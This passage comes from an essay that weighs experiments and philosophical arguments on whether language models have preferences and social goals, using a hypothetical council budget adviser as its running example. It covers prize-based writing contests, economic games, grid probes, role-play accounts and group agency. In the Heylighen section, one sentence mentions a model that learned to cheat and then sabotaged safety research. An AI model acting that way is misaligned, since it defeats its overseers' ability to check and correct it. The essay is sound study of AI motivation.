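The researchers first repeated the forced choices with four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and political policies. They held back some of each model's choices, which the fitted scale predicted with an average accuracy of 0.944. Most of the preferences were unsurprising. For example, five of the seven models put expanding the child tax credit to reduce child poverty among their top three policies. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the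 experiment, reports that the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

The models then entered writing competitions. They wrote essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt said a sponsor would fund a particular outcome as the prize if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for a prize from the top third of its own ranking and once for a prize from the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair of entries in both orders, without knowing the prizes, and could call a tie.

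Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks to try other ways of changing the quality of the work. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to try hard against not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
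| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred prizes made no detectable difference. The judges called a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between entries for preferred and dispreferred prizes, which also suggests that the entries were very similar. Urging the models to try hard, by contrast, improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, deepened the essays' arguments, and made the translations more fluent.

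Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several explanations for the missing effect. Urging could still improve the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. A wider gap in utility between the two prizes didn't help, and a prize of 1,000 human lives produced no better work than no prize at all. Letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference affects what a model does in other settings.

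The models may not have believed in the sponsor. A chatbot, like a person, has good reason to doubt a promise to save 1,000 lives in exchange for an essay. The harmful prizes are partial evidence against this explanation, because they came in the same kind of implausible story and still made the work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A model might write worse out of a trained reluctance to go along with harm, whether or not it believed the money would be paid. Disbelief could therefore still explain the results for the ordinary prizes.

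The experiment also had no human comparison group. Many professional translators would do equally careful work whether the fee went to pandas or to cockroaches, but we wouldn't conclude that they have no preference between the two. Zhou and Ackerman contrast the models with biological creatures, whose preferences they expect to motivate behaviour. To support that contrast, they would need to have people write the same essays for the same prizes.

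The results with harmful prizes also show that some outcomes affect the quality of the models' work. In the other comparison, even a dispreferred prize was usually a good thing, because in three of the four domains it saved a person's or an animal's life. The experiment may therefore have only compared good prizes with better ones, a concern that the policy results partly address. The models' least preferred policies included a total ban on abortion and mass deportations, which they consistently rejected in the forced choices, but preferred policies had no clear advantage in that domain either.

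Effort is only one possible sign of a goal. The budget adviser might write equally polished drafts whatever prize the council offers, and still fill every draft with measures that help the poor. Zhou and Ackerman's result is strong evidence against treating a utility scale as a list of goals the models pursue, but it doesn't show that they have no goals.

### Choosing tasks and giving advice

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, that language models behave as if they have motivation. They tested five older models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models rated their motivation to do each of more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the researchers offered a model two tasks, told it to pick one and do it, and stopped it once it had picked. Models tended to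 pick the task they had rated higher. When a model was offered the same pair twice and picked the same task both times, its rating for that task was on average 12 points higher than its rating for the other.

Models also tended to do better work on tasks they had rated higher, with an average correlation of about 0.33 between the rating before a task and the quality of the result. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a task's difficulty might explain both. For example, models gave low ratings to counting from one to a billion, which they would also do badly.

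Nahum and colleagues also found that telling a model in the prompt that its effort would make no real difference reliably made its work worse, while promising it $1,000 had mixed effects. As in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models responded much more reliably to text about how hard to try than to a reward.

The choices are harder to dismiss, since the ratings predicted them across separate sessions. But the models were choosing between activities such as coding and counting, and a preference for coding isn't a social goal. Some ratings were for activities a model can't pursue, such as volunteering at an animal shelter. The models reported high motivation for this, although the human participants expected it to motivate people but not AI systems. Most likely, the models gave this rating because they had learned from human writing how people feel about animal shelters.

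Giving advice is closer to the budget adviser's job. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that earlier experiments usually told models how to act, so obedience could explain the results. The study instead looked at whether a model's preferences between entities showed up in its other behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences matched the models' donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

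An adviser like this could steer a town's grants towards the charities it favours while doing the calculations equally well for all of them. The match between preferences and advice is not very surprising, though, because writing "I prefer this charity" is similar to writing "give to this charity". The refusals are better evidence because a refusal changes what the user gets.

### Fair shares, in one-off choices and in games

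Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested fairness more directly in *What Do LLMs Want?*, using models with downloadable weights, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 4. In their version of the dictator game, a model divides a pot of money with another player. If the other player rejects the offer, the model keeps everything, so a purely selfish player should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and its output described this as rational self-interest. Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

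To measure this fairness, Cook and colleagues assumed that a model values offering a share p of the pot at

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the model keeps. α sets the penalty for having more than the other player, and β sets the penalty for having less. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an even split is worth 0.5, so a player that chooses without randomness should split evenly if α is above 0.5. The estimate of α for OLMo 2 was about 3.7. Cook and colleagues put the comparable human figure at about 0.42, which makes most of these models look fairer than people.

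But the fairness depended heavily on the role the prompt gave the model. When Mistral Small 3.1 advised "Player A" on what to offer, it recommended about 1% of the pot. When an otherwise similar prompt told it to be Player A, it offered about 44%. Llama 4 Scout changed similarly. A town council using such a model as an adviser shouldn't expect the generosity it shows as a player. Cook and colleagues also found that models tended to keep more when the decision was presented as a currency exchange.

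Some models also recognised the game and cited research on how people play it. Cook and colleagues warn that a model may be answering like an economics student who knows the textbook result. An even split would then reflect what the model had learned about the game, and would be weak evidence about whether it pursues fairness elsewhere.

Abels and colleagues compared one-off choices with longer games in October 2026, using Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The one-off choices came from fifteen tests, most of them established instruments in economics and psychology. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and someone else, and in others it could give up tokens to retire permits for carbon emissions. The games lasted one to five rounds and had a scripted partner, whose rule the prompt disclosed:

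- In the public goods game, paying in tokens costs the payer something but benefits the partner more.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose much of what they have kept if they don't pay in enough between them.
- In the common-pool game, both players draw on a shared stock, which collapses if they take too much.

The choices also had environmental effects, which the prompt stated in numbers but which never changed anyone's tokens. The researchers described what a model was after with one formula, leaving out a scaling factor:

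U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

X is the model's total, Y is its partner's total, and E is the effect on the environment. θₘ is the weight on tokens, and θₐ is the partner's share of that weight. θ_eq is the weight on avoiding inequality, and θ_env is the weight on the environment. Suppose that only tokens matter, and that by contributing one token, the model loses 0.5 and its partner gains 0.8. If θₐ is 0.5, contributing changes U by 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15, so the model should contribute. If θₐ is 0, contributing changes U by −0.5, so the model should keep the token.

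In the one-off tests, all three models had a θₐ of about one half, so they valued a token for someone else about as much as one for themselves. In every game, θₐ was close to zero. Their concern for the environment was high in the tests, much lower in the games, and almost absent in the common-pool game. Their dislike of inequality was close to zero throughout.

The language models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted, even after Abels and colleagues accounted for poor planning. A language model could fail to see how generosity would benefit it later, so their statistical model included limited foresight and careless choices, using the same exponential rule for imperfect choice as MEG. They also looked separately at final rounds, where nothing is left to plan for, and found the same result.

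A more plausible explanation is that a prompt describing a game makes the model act as a player who should score well. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they can't tell how much the wording mattered. Even so, if a council used standard questions to test an adviser's concern for others, the adviser could give reassuring answers and then negotiate selfishly.

Instructions strongly affected the models' choices. The researchers also gave the models personas, such as someone who cares only about the environment, and the models' choices broadly followed them, though how closely depended on the game. For the purely environmental persona, the formula's weight on the environment should have been 1. It averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

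### A model's map of the grid

None of these experiments shows what a model believes about its situation, so a strange choice might come from a strange goal or from a mistake. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate the two in grid experiments with OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B. The model made more wrong moves when the grid was bigger or had more walls. The researchers asked whether those moves might be sensible given what the model took the grid to look like.

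The researchers trained a probe to predict what was in each square. Only about 70% of the squares in the resulting maps were correct, but the model and the goal were on average less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the best move on each decoded map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one.

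Decoding could also show whether the adviser that passed over harbour projects was misjudging them, if engineers could read its forecast for the harbour. However, the grid result is only moderately strong. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can match a faulty map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded maps, which suggests that the probe missed some of what the model had represented.

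The share of squares the probe got right fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may be replacing a general picture of the grid with a decision about where to step. But altering the activity at single layers didn't have the effect on the model's moves that it would have if one layer controlled them. Only altering all layers at once had an effect, so the causal evidence is weaker than in the maze experiments.

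In a further test, on grids with two equally short paths, the model took the path with the useless key about two-thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these grids, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. A budget adviser could similarly favor new roads, for instance, if it had read many budgets in which they accompany growth.

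### Newer and stronger models

These experiments on behaviour don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, and Zhou and Ackerman say they didn't test the newest models available because of cost. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable, so a preference that has no effect on a small model's essays might affect a larger model's.

For *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) surveyed eight models in November about what the world is like. The eight included two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models agreed that people are equal and interdependent, that the social and political order is unjust, and that cooperation is better than its alternatives. They described the world as less good and less safe than the average person does, although Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average.

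Training seems to explain some of this gloom. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B before and after it was trained to be an assistant, and before that training, its answers on whether the world is good and safe were within the human range. Many of the models' moral and social positions also changed when a short prompt told them they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes.

A council could learn from such a survey that an AI adviser will probably call an unequal town unjust, but not whether the adviser would do anything about it. The stronger models might well do more than the smaller ones, but a survey of their opinions can't show whether they would.

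### Which experiment would tell the council most?

Forced choices are a good tool if the council only wants to know which outcomes the adviser will endorse. They can also reveal professed values that the adviser would deny if asked directly, as with the exchange rates between lives. Self-ratings can provide further evidence, but the council should collect them in a different session from the behaviour they are meant to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* suggests that some of the agreement between self-ratings and behaviour within a session arises because the model's earlier answers are still in its context. Giving a model a persona made its self-descriptions more consistent across sessions but did not make them predict its behaviour.

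The council could learn more from the adviser's choices under uncertainty. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then work out how bad the different outcomes would have to be for that decision to make sense. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a flood at 10% and recommends a wall that would certainly stop it. If the adviser is choosing sensibly, it must be treating the flood as at least ten times as bad as the cost of the wall. The council could then check whether the adviser gives a flood in the poor district the same weight as one in the rich district. But the result depends on the adviser's stated probabilities, which may be no more reliable than its other statements.

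Offering a prize tests whether an outcome makes a model work harder, but a null result doesn't show what the model does with the work itself. The grid experiments are better evidence of a model pursuing a goal, because the model changed its route when a door was locked, though reaching a square is a much simpler goal than making life in a town fair.

The games are the best available test of a social goal because the same goal calls for different choices in each. A player who wants as many tokens as possible should keep them in the public goods game, often contribute them to avoid a collective loss, and hold back from draining a shared stock. Without a persona, the three models' choices fitted that aim in all three games, so maximizing their own score is the best-supported goal there. Concern for the partner or the environment influenced their choices much more when the prompt told them to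 have it. If the budget adviser pursues a social goal, then, it is more likely to come from the council's instruction to "promote prosperity" than from anything the adviser says it values.

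## Must a system care about an outcome to have it as a goal?

The philosopher John Haugeland remarked in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". The remark suggests an objection that a defender of the tool argument can fall back on: a thing with nothing at stake has no goals of its own, however well it does its job. Suppose the adviser passes every test the council can think of, but the town goes bankrupt anyway. The councillors would lose sleep and might lose their seats, but nothing would happen to the adviser.

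### Goals that come from staying alive

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the objection a precise form. They start from an idea that they think most definitions of agency share, that an agent does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They then spell this out as three conditions for autonomous agency:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
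- **Normativity:** this self-maintenance makes some things good for the system and others bad.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and it regulates them by those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its membrane and the molecules inside it, so sugar is good for it and some chemicals are poisonous to it, whatever anybody thinks. It swims towards the sugar and away from those chemicals. The third condition excludes cases like a patient whom a nurse looks after, because the nursing serves the patient's norms but the nurse is the one acting.

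Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. A model fails the first because people and data centres keep it in existence, and its own activity doesn't change it. It fails the second because nothing it does puts it at risk, and the error score used to train it is external to its operation. It partly fails the third because it waits for a prompt and then reacts. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They concede that added memory, planning and tools make a model less passive.

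Some of their evidence is out of date. They took it as a sign of missing norms that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, but coding agents now test their own code. This doesn't affect their main claim, because the standard that the code should pass its tests still has nothing to do with keeping the agent in existence. Their claim depends on the premise that a norm belongs to a system only if it arises from the system's self-maintenance. Popa used almost the same general definition of agency without that premise, and counted a mental-health app as an agent.

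The premise is very plausible for bacteria, but much less so for social goals. A woman with weeks to live may spend them campaigning for a children's clinic. The clinic is her goal, although it does nothing to keep her alive. Barandiaran and Almendros answer such cases by saying that people also maintain themselves at a second level, as a network of habits and commitments. In one of their examples, a philosopher struggles to write well, and this goal ultimately rests on preserving an identity. The campaign might sustain the woman's identity in the same way.

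That answer makes the conditions easier for machines to meet, because a network of habits doesn't need a metabolism. If the adviser kept a record of its past decisions, learned from them, and used them to decide what kind of budget it would refuse to write, it would have at least the beginnings of a self-sustaining pattern. Today's models mostly lack one because developers freeze the network after training, but that is an engineering decision they could change.

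Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evolution in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things die if they stop rebuilding themselves. Natural selection gave them what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad move before it can kill. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry that would otherwise have killed it. In humans, feelings, beliefs and social norms add further layers of selectors.

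Developers and users select AI systems for being useful. If the power fails in a data centre, the AI system just stops, and the staff try to restore the power. Heylighen concludes that such systems have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", and that they can at most form subgoals of a goal that a user supplies.

The argument depends on the historical premise that only a drive that evolved for survival can make values inherent. Its conclusion about users is too strong, because the model that sabotaged safety research after learning to cheat was not serving any user's goal. Heylighen also says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and that at the most basic level an organism cares only about its own survival and its offspring's. This explains why a fox wants hens, but it doesn't explain social goals, such as a councillor wanting strangers to prosper. The councillor probably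 got much of that concern from parents, neighbours and books, which is closer to how a language model gets its preferences.

Heylighen makes a stronger point in saying that biological values persist outside interactions with users. A thirsty animal looks for water whether or not anyone asks it to, while the adviser writes a budget when the council runs it. The council could test how far this difference goes by leaving the adviser running with access to local data and seeing whether it does anything about a factory closure that nobody has mentioned.

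### Acting without understanding

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) thinks language models are a new kind of agent, between minds and mere tools, that can act successfully and learn to do better without intelligence or understanding. A sea wave also affects the world, but it can't learn to do so more successfully. Barandiaran and Almendros find this notion of agency too broad. They point out that reaching for a bicycle is an action, whereas being pushed towards it by the wind is not, so a system's outputs aren't automatically actions.

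Floridi's essay has implications for goals, though it isn't about them. A torpedo can chase its target without understanding anything, so Floridi can accept that the adviser pursues higher household income. He would find it much harder to accept that the adviser pursues prosperity itself, because that seems to require some understanding of what the income figures are for.

How much we can say therefore depends on whether Floridi is right that the models understand nothing. Part of the evidence was that ChatGPT, in early 2023, failed a riddle that asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Current models solve such riddles easily, and Floridi already noted that developers were correcting such errors. The more lasting argument is that models work on the form of texts, not their meaning. But suppose the adviser notices that nursery fees are inflating the income figures, explains why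 this matters, and changes its budget. If it can do all that by working on form, working on form is enough for pursuing prosperity as such, whether or not we call it understanding.

### Playing a part

When the adviser writes "I want this town to prosper", it isn't obvious what "I" refers to. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes chatbots as role-playing, and says they may play a whole distribution of characters at once instead of a single fixed one. A model gives some probability to many continuations of a conversation, which suit different characters. If the council ran the same conversation ten times, it might get an adviser who champions prosperity nine times and one who mostly wants to cut spending once. On this account, the professed value belongs to the character and not to the model playing it.

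In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks what moves a model wants to make in a conversation. Frankish is deliberately generous and adopts Dennett's intentional stance. In a test, ChatGPT said that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, that he wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an admirer who wanted to see the town where he married should go there. We could hardly have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT a belief about where the wedding took place. Frankish concludes that language models have many beliefs.

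Desires are different, because Dennett's method is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs, and Frankish can't find any need that a language model would satisfy by informing or helping us. A chess computer doesn't play for fun or to pass the time, so the only basic desire we should attribute to it is to play chess. Similarly, Frankish thinks a language model wants only to play the "chat game". In this one-player game, text arrives from an unknown source, and the player must reply as a cooperative human speaker would, with something informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Frankish calls the models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot and want almost nothing. On this view, the budget adviser wouldn't be advising anyone, because speakers advise people in order to influence them.

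Frankish considers why we shouldn't say the same about people. Their words are connected with a vast amount of other behaviour, and we need a wider range of desires to make sense of it all. If we had only their words to go on, perhaps we should say the same about them.

This is a good answer, but it undermines the conclusion once a language model can do more than chat. Suppose the adviser checks tax records, writes to landlords about empty shops, and drops the plan when rents go up. We can then predict its next step much better by assuming it wants household income to rise than by assuming it wants to play the chat game. Frankish could insist that it has no needs, but if desires are whatever we need to attribute for prediction, a system without needs can still have a desire, provided that attributing it predicts well. Frankish's account is still hard to improve on for a chatbot that only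 talks.

The comparison with actors has a similar limit. An actor playing a doctor doesn't cure anyone, but if the adviser plays a town treasurer and has access to the payment system, it can move the town's actual money. Actors also have their own aims, such as getting paid or going home, which explain why they stop acting if the theatre catches fire. If the model had such aims behind the character it plays, the character's goal would be merely a pretence.

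### The model, the character or neither

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), sets aside whether the models have real desires and speaks of quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for an outcome if we can interpret its behaviour as wanting that outcome. In passages that Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes, Chalmers admits that quasi-desires are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner has a quasi-desire to cross the apartment. Chalmers then considers four candidates for the thing that has them:

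- The model is a set of trained numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them.
- A hardware instance is a copy running on particular machines, but one conversation may pass between several copies, and one copy may serve many conversations.
- A virtual instance is a single running model spread over several machines, but a company can switch models in mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.
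- A thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the record of the conversation so far.

Chalmers favours the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea using the example of an online shopping cart. No single computer contains the cart, but it is real, and customers can rely on it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting partner is an illusion. Computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may handle successive steps of one conversation, with only a written record connecting them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, not inside any one computer.

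One of Keeling and Street's two comparisons is with two friends playing a queen and a bard in the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. An onlooker can predict the game by attributing desires to the queen and the bard, but the players' own beliefs and desires predict it at least as well, and also explain what happens when somebody breaks character. The characters are therefore not minds in addition to the players'. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no player behind it. They cite early evidence that, outside the dialogue format, a trained assistant behaves much like a model that only continues text.

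The second comparison is with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who disagreed about what Wilson wanted couldn't settle it by observing the ball, but two users who disagree about a chatbot's character can ask it something and see which of them was right. Keeling and Street therefore think it plausible, on a theory like Dennett's, that the character itself has beliefs and desires, though they don't claim to have shown that the theory is true.

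Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once when a user tells it to play a villain. Congdon sees them as predictions that fit the context, not as psychological states, but allows that a few preferences seem to persist throughout a model, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare.

The council can test this by changing one thing at a time and seeing what happens to the goal. It could prompt the adviser to play a ruthless investor. If the adviser still protects the poorest households, the goal belongs to the model; if it stops, the goal belonged to the character it played before. The council could also switch to another company's model and keep the instructions and records. If the new drafts continued the old plan, the goal would belong to the thread, or to the adviser as a whole system. If the goal came and went when nothing had changed, there would be no reason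 to attribute it to any of them.

So far the evidence mostly supports attributing the goal to the character the model plays, because in the economic games a persona largely determined what the models pursued. A character's goal can still affect a real budget, but the council can rely on it only while the model stays in that role.

### What the main theories of desire require

Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, defend a broadly functionalist case for "language agents", programs that add memory and planning to a language model. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers built. Each resident had a plain-English description of its job, relationships and goals. One resident's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day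 party. The program passed this goal and the relevant memories to the model, which wrote a plan for each day and revised it as things happened. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask what several theories imply about such an agent:

| Theory | What it takes to want the party | Does the agent want it? |
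|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | A tendency to act in ways that would bring the party about if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as that of a rational agent who wants the party | Yes |
| Representationalism | An inner representation of the party that helps to cause the behaviour in the way common sense expects | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | Similar tendencies, plus a tendency to have certain conscious experiences | A borderline case if it isn't conscious |
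| Hedonic theory | A tendency to feel pleasure when the party seems to be happening | No, if it can't feel |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that psychology finds desire to have in humans | Possibly not |

The third "yes" needs more evidence. The agent represents its goal as an English sentence in a file, but the researchers put the sentence there, so at first it is only evidence of an assigned purpose. It becomes part of a desire if it influences what the agent does. To check, the researchers could delete the sentence and see whether the invitations stop. If the agent still planned a party, perhaps because its training text contains many parties in mid-February, the sentence had no effect on whether it planned one.

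None of the first three theories requires an agent to have something at stake. Someone who makes the stake objection must therefore either reject all three or accept that the agent wants the party and argue that wanting isn't enough. The second option is more promising. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a strange disposition to turn on any switched-off radio he sees. In one sense he wants the radios on, but he may find nothing appealing about their being on.

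Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction is genuine when a disposition comes from reasoning towards one's basic goals rather than from compulsion or habit. An agent that plans how to get to a party would qualify. But the radio man could also be good at choosing means to his end. He might fetch a ladder to reach a radio on a high shelf and still see nothing good about turning it on.

### Wanting, caring and feeling

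Wanting an outcome here means having it as a goal and pursuing it. Caring about it also means treating it as worth having for its own sake. People who care about a town, for example, look into problems nobody asked them about, distrust figures that seem too good, and give up other things they want. Feeling something about an outcome means finding it pleasant or distressing. The three usually occur together in people, but they don't have to. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a possible agent whose moral desires lead it to act from duty without pleasure, and such an agent seems to care.

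On two opposing views of wellbeing, the adviser doesn't need to be capable of doing well itself to want the town to do well. The first is the desire-satisfaction theory, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call perhaps the most popular theory of wellbeing. It holds that a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied. If that is right, an adviser that wanted the town to prosper would benefit when the town did, so its concern for others would give it wellbeing rather than require it to have wellbeing already. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that welfare requires sentience, the capacity to feel. That would mean an adviser that can't feel gains nothing when its desires are satisfied, but not that it has no desires.

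Being able to do well or badly isn't sufficient for having a social goal either. Newborn babies can do well or badly, but they don't have goals like fairness or peace. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that current models behave as though some things are good for them and others bad, but this is little evidence that they have a social goal.

A system doesn't seem to need feelings to pursue prosperity or peace. It can pursue a fixed measure of prosperity, such as total income, just by wanting it to rise. To pursue prosperity itself, it must also care in the practical sense, because it has to keep checking the measure against how people are doing. Similarly, wanting fewer killings is enough to pursue negative peace, but positive peace requires a continuing interest in how people's lives could go better.

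Having nothing at stake can make it easier to be fair, which is why referees shouldn't bet on their own matches. In the economic games, even a pretend stake seems to have made the models less generous. Someone who makes the stake objection could reply that people learn what unfairness is by suffering it. That may be how most of us learn, but it isn't the only way, since a judge can recognise an unfair contract without ever having signed one.

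The case for requiring feeling is strongest when the goal is wellbeing, but even there feeling is a useful source of evidence rather than a requirement. Someone who has never been lonely may design a care home that keeps residents warm and well fed but leaves them lonely and miserable. But doctors who have never given birth can ease labour pain because they ask patients about it and watch how they respond, and an AI system could learn about loneliness in much the same way. The exception is when someone's wellbeing partly depends on another's feelings. If a widow needs someone to be sorry for her loss, a system that feels nothing can meet that need only by finding a person who is sorry.

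## Do companies show that things other than people can have goals?

A company has no feelings, body or childhood, yet people routinely say that companies seek profit and that states seek peace. Many philosophers think such statements can be literally true. If they are right, something other than a person can have a goal.

Companies also matter to the tool argument because they are artefacts. People set them up for a purpose and usually write it down. Suppose a doctor founds a charity to rid a valley of malaria. The charity succeeds thirty years after her death, and instead of closing down, it starts treating tuberculosis. Her purpose explains why the charity exists, but she never planned for it to treat tuberculosis, so if the charity now has a goal, that goal can hardly be hers.

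### When a decision is the company's own

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a company can have intentions of its own, not just those of the people currently running it, because it has a "corporate internal decision structure". This structure consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what, and a set of rules, including the company's settled policies, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. A manager who orders cement for her garden is buying it for herself, but if she orders it for the company's new warehouse, within her budget and by the usual procedure, the company is buying it, even if she privately thinks the warehouse is a mistake.

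Rules about what counts as a decision are not enough for a goal, though. A chess club could have a rule that the toss of a coin settles where it meets, and the club wouldn't want heads. Christian List and Philip Pettit therefore ask for more in their book *Group Agency*. As List (2021) explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent needs:

- states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs
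- states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs

A bakery chain can meet all three conditions. Its adopted sales forecast serves as a belief, and its profit target serves as a goal. When flour becomes more expensive, the chain raises its prices. When customers leave, it restores the old prices and closes two shops instead.

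List takes this literally because he thinks we can't explain what some groups do in any other way. Economists apply the same models of rational choice to companies as to individuals, and many scholars of international relations apply them to states. List suggests that a profit-maximising company fits the textbook picture of a self-interested agent better than any human. He also argues that, in science generally, if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has the property. We believe in gravity on much the same grounds. Unlike Dennett, List treats successful prediction as evidence that something is an agent, rather than as what makes it one.

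The argument doesn't cover every group. The pedestrians on a street share no goal, and List regards strikers, or villagers working together on a public project, as cooperating individuals, not as group agents. But the members of a group agent don't have to agree. A state may seek peace with its neighbour while half the cabinet would rather fight. Suppose it withdraws troops from the border, offers a trade deal when the withdrawal gets no response, and keeps making offers after an election has replaced every minister. "The state seeks peace" then explains these actions better than a list of what each minister wanted. Pettit (2023), who also counts states as group agents, adds that the members must go along with the arrangement, and that the group must have a voice that can speak for it and be able to make commitments.

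### Three directors and a plant

The discursive dilemma shows that "the board believes the plant is safe" can't always be just short for "most of the directors believe the plant is safe." An individualist, who thinks that only people are agents, may read it that way. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, presents the dilemma as a wider version of a paradox that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

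Three directors agree to open a new plant if it is both affordable and safe, and not otherwise. They then vote on each question:

| | Is it affordable? | Is it safe? | Should we open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the board contradicts itself if it adopts the majority's view on every question. It then holds that the plant is affordable, that it is safe, that the board should open any plant that is both, and that it shouldn't open this one. *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, an article on when groups bear responsibility, gives majority-rule voting as an example of a procedure that can make a group an agent, but a board evidently needs more than majority voting to be one.

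The board could let the votes on cost and safety settle the matter. It would then open the plant, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If it voted only on whether to open the plant, it would reject it. To justify that, it would have to say that the plant was unaffordable or that it was unsafe, and most of the directors disagree with each of those statements. Letting one director decide everything would also keep the board consistent, but it would still overrule the majority on something. If Ann decides, the board opens a plant that most directors oppose, and if Ben decides, it says the plant is unsafe when most directors think it is safe. As long as the board keeps to its rule and answers all three questions consistently, it must hold at least one view that the majority rejects.

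Sometimes no member shares the group's view. Suppose the directors add the condition that local residents must want the plant, and each of the three directors thinks that exactly two of the three conditions hold, but each rejects a different one. Every condition then gets two votes out of three. If the board goes by those votes, it opens a plant that no director thinks it should open.

The votes can take place at different meetings. A board may settle the cost in January and the safety in March, tell its bank about both, and find in June that most directors oppose the plant. Pettit argues that any group that professes purposes will face this dilemma, and that it has to keep its judgements consistent as a group instead of relying on each member to be consistent.

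So we can't always work out the board's view on a question from the directors' views on the same question. But the directors' votes and the voting rule together still completely determine the board's view. The dilemma doesn't show that the board has a goal, either. If a hundred people guess how many beans are in a jar, the average may be a number nobody guessed, but the crowd isn't trying to do anything. The plant is part of a goal only if the board acts on its judgements, for instance by looking for another site when the chosen one floods.

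### Can we always talk about the members instead?

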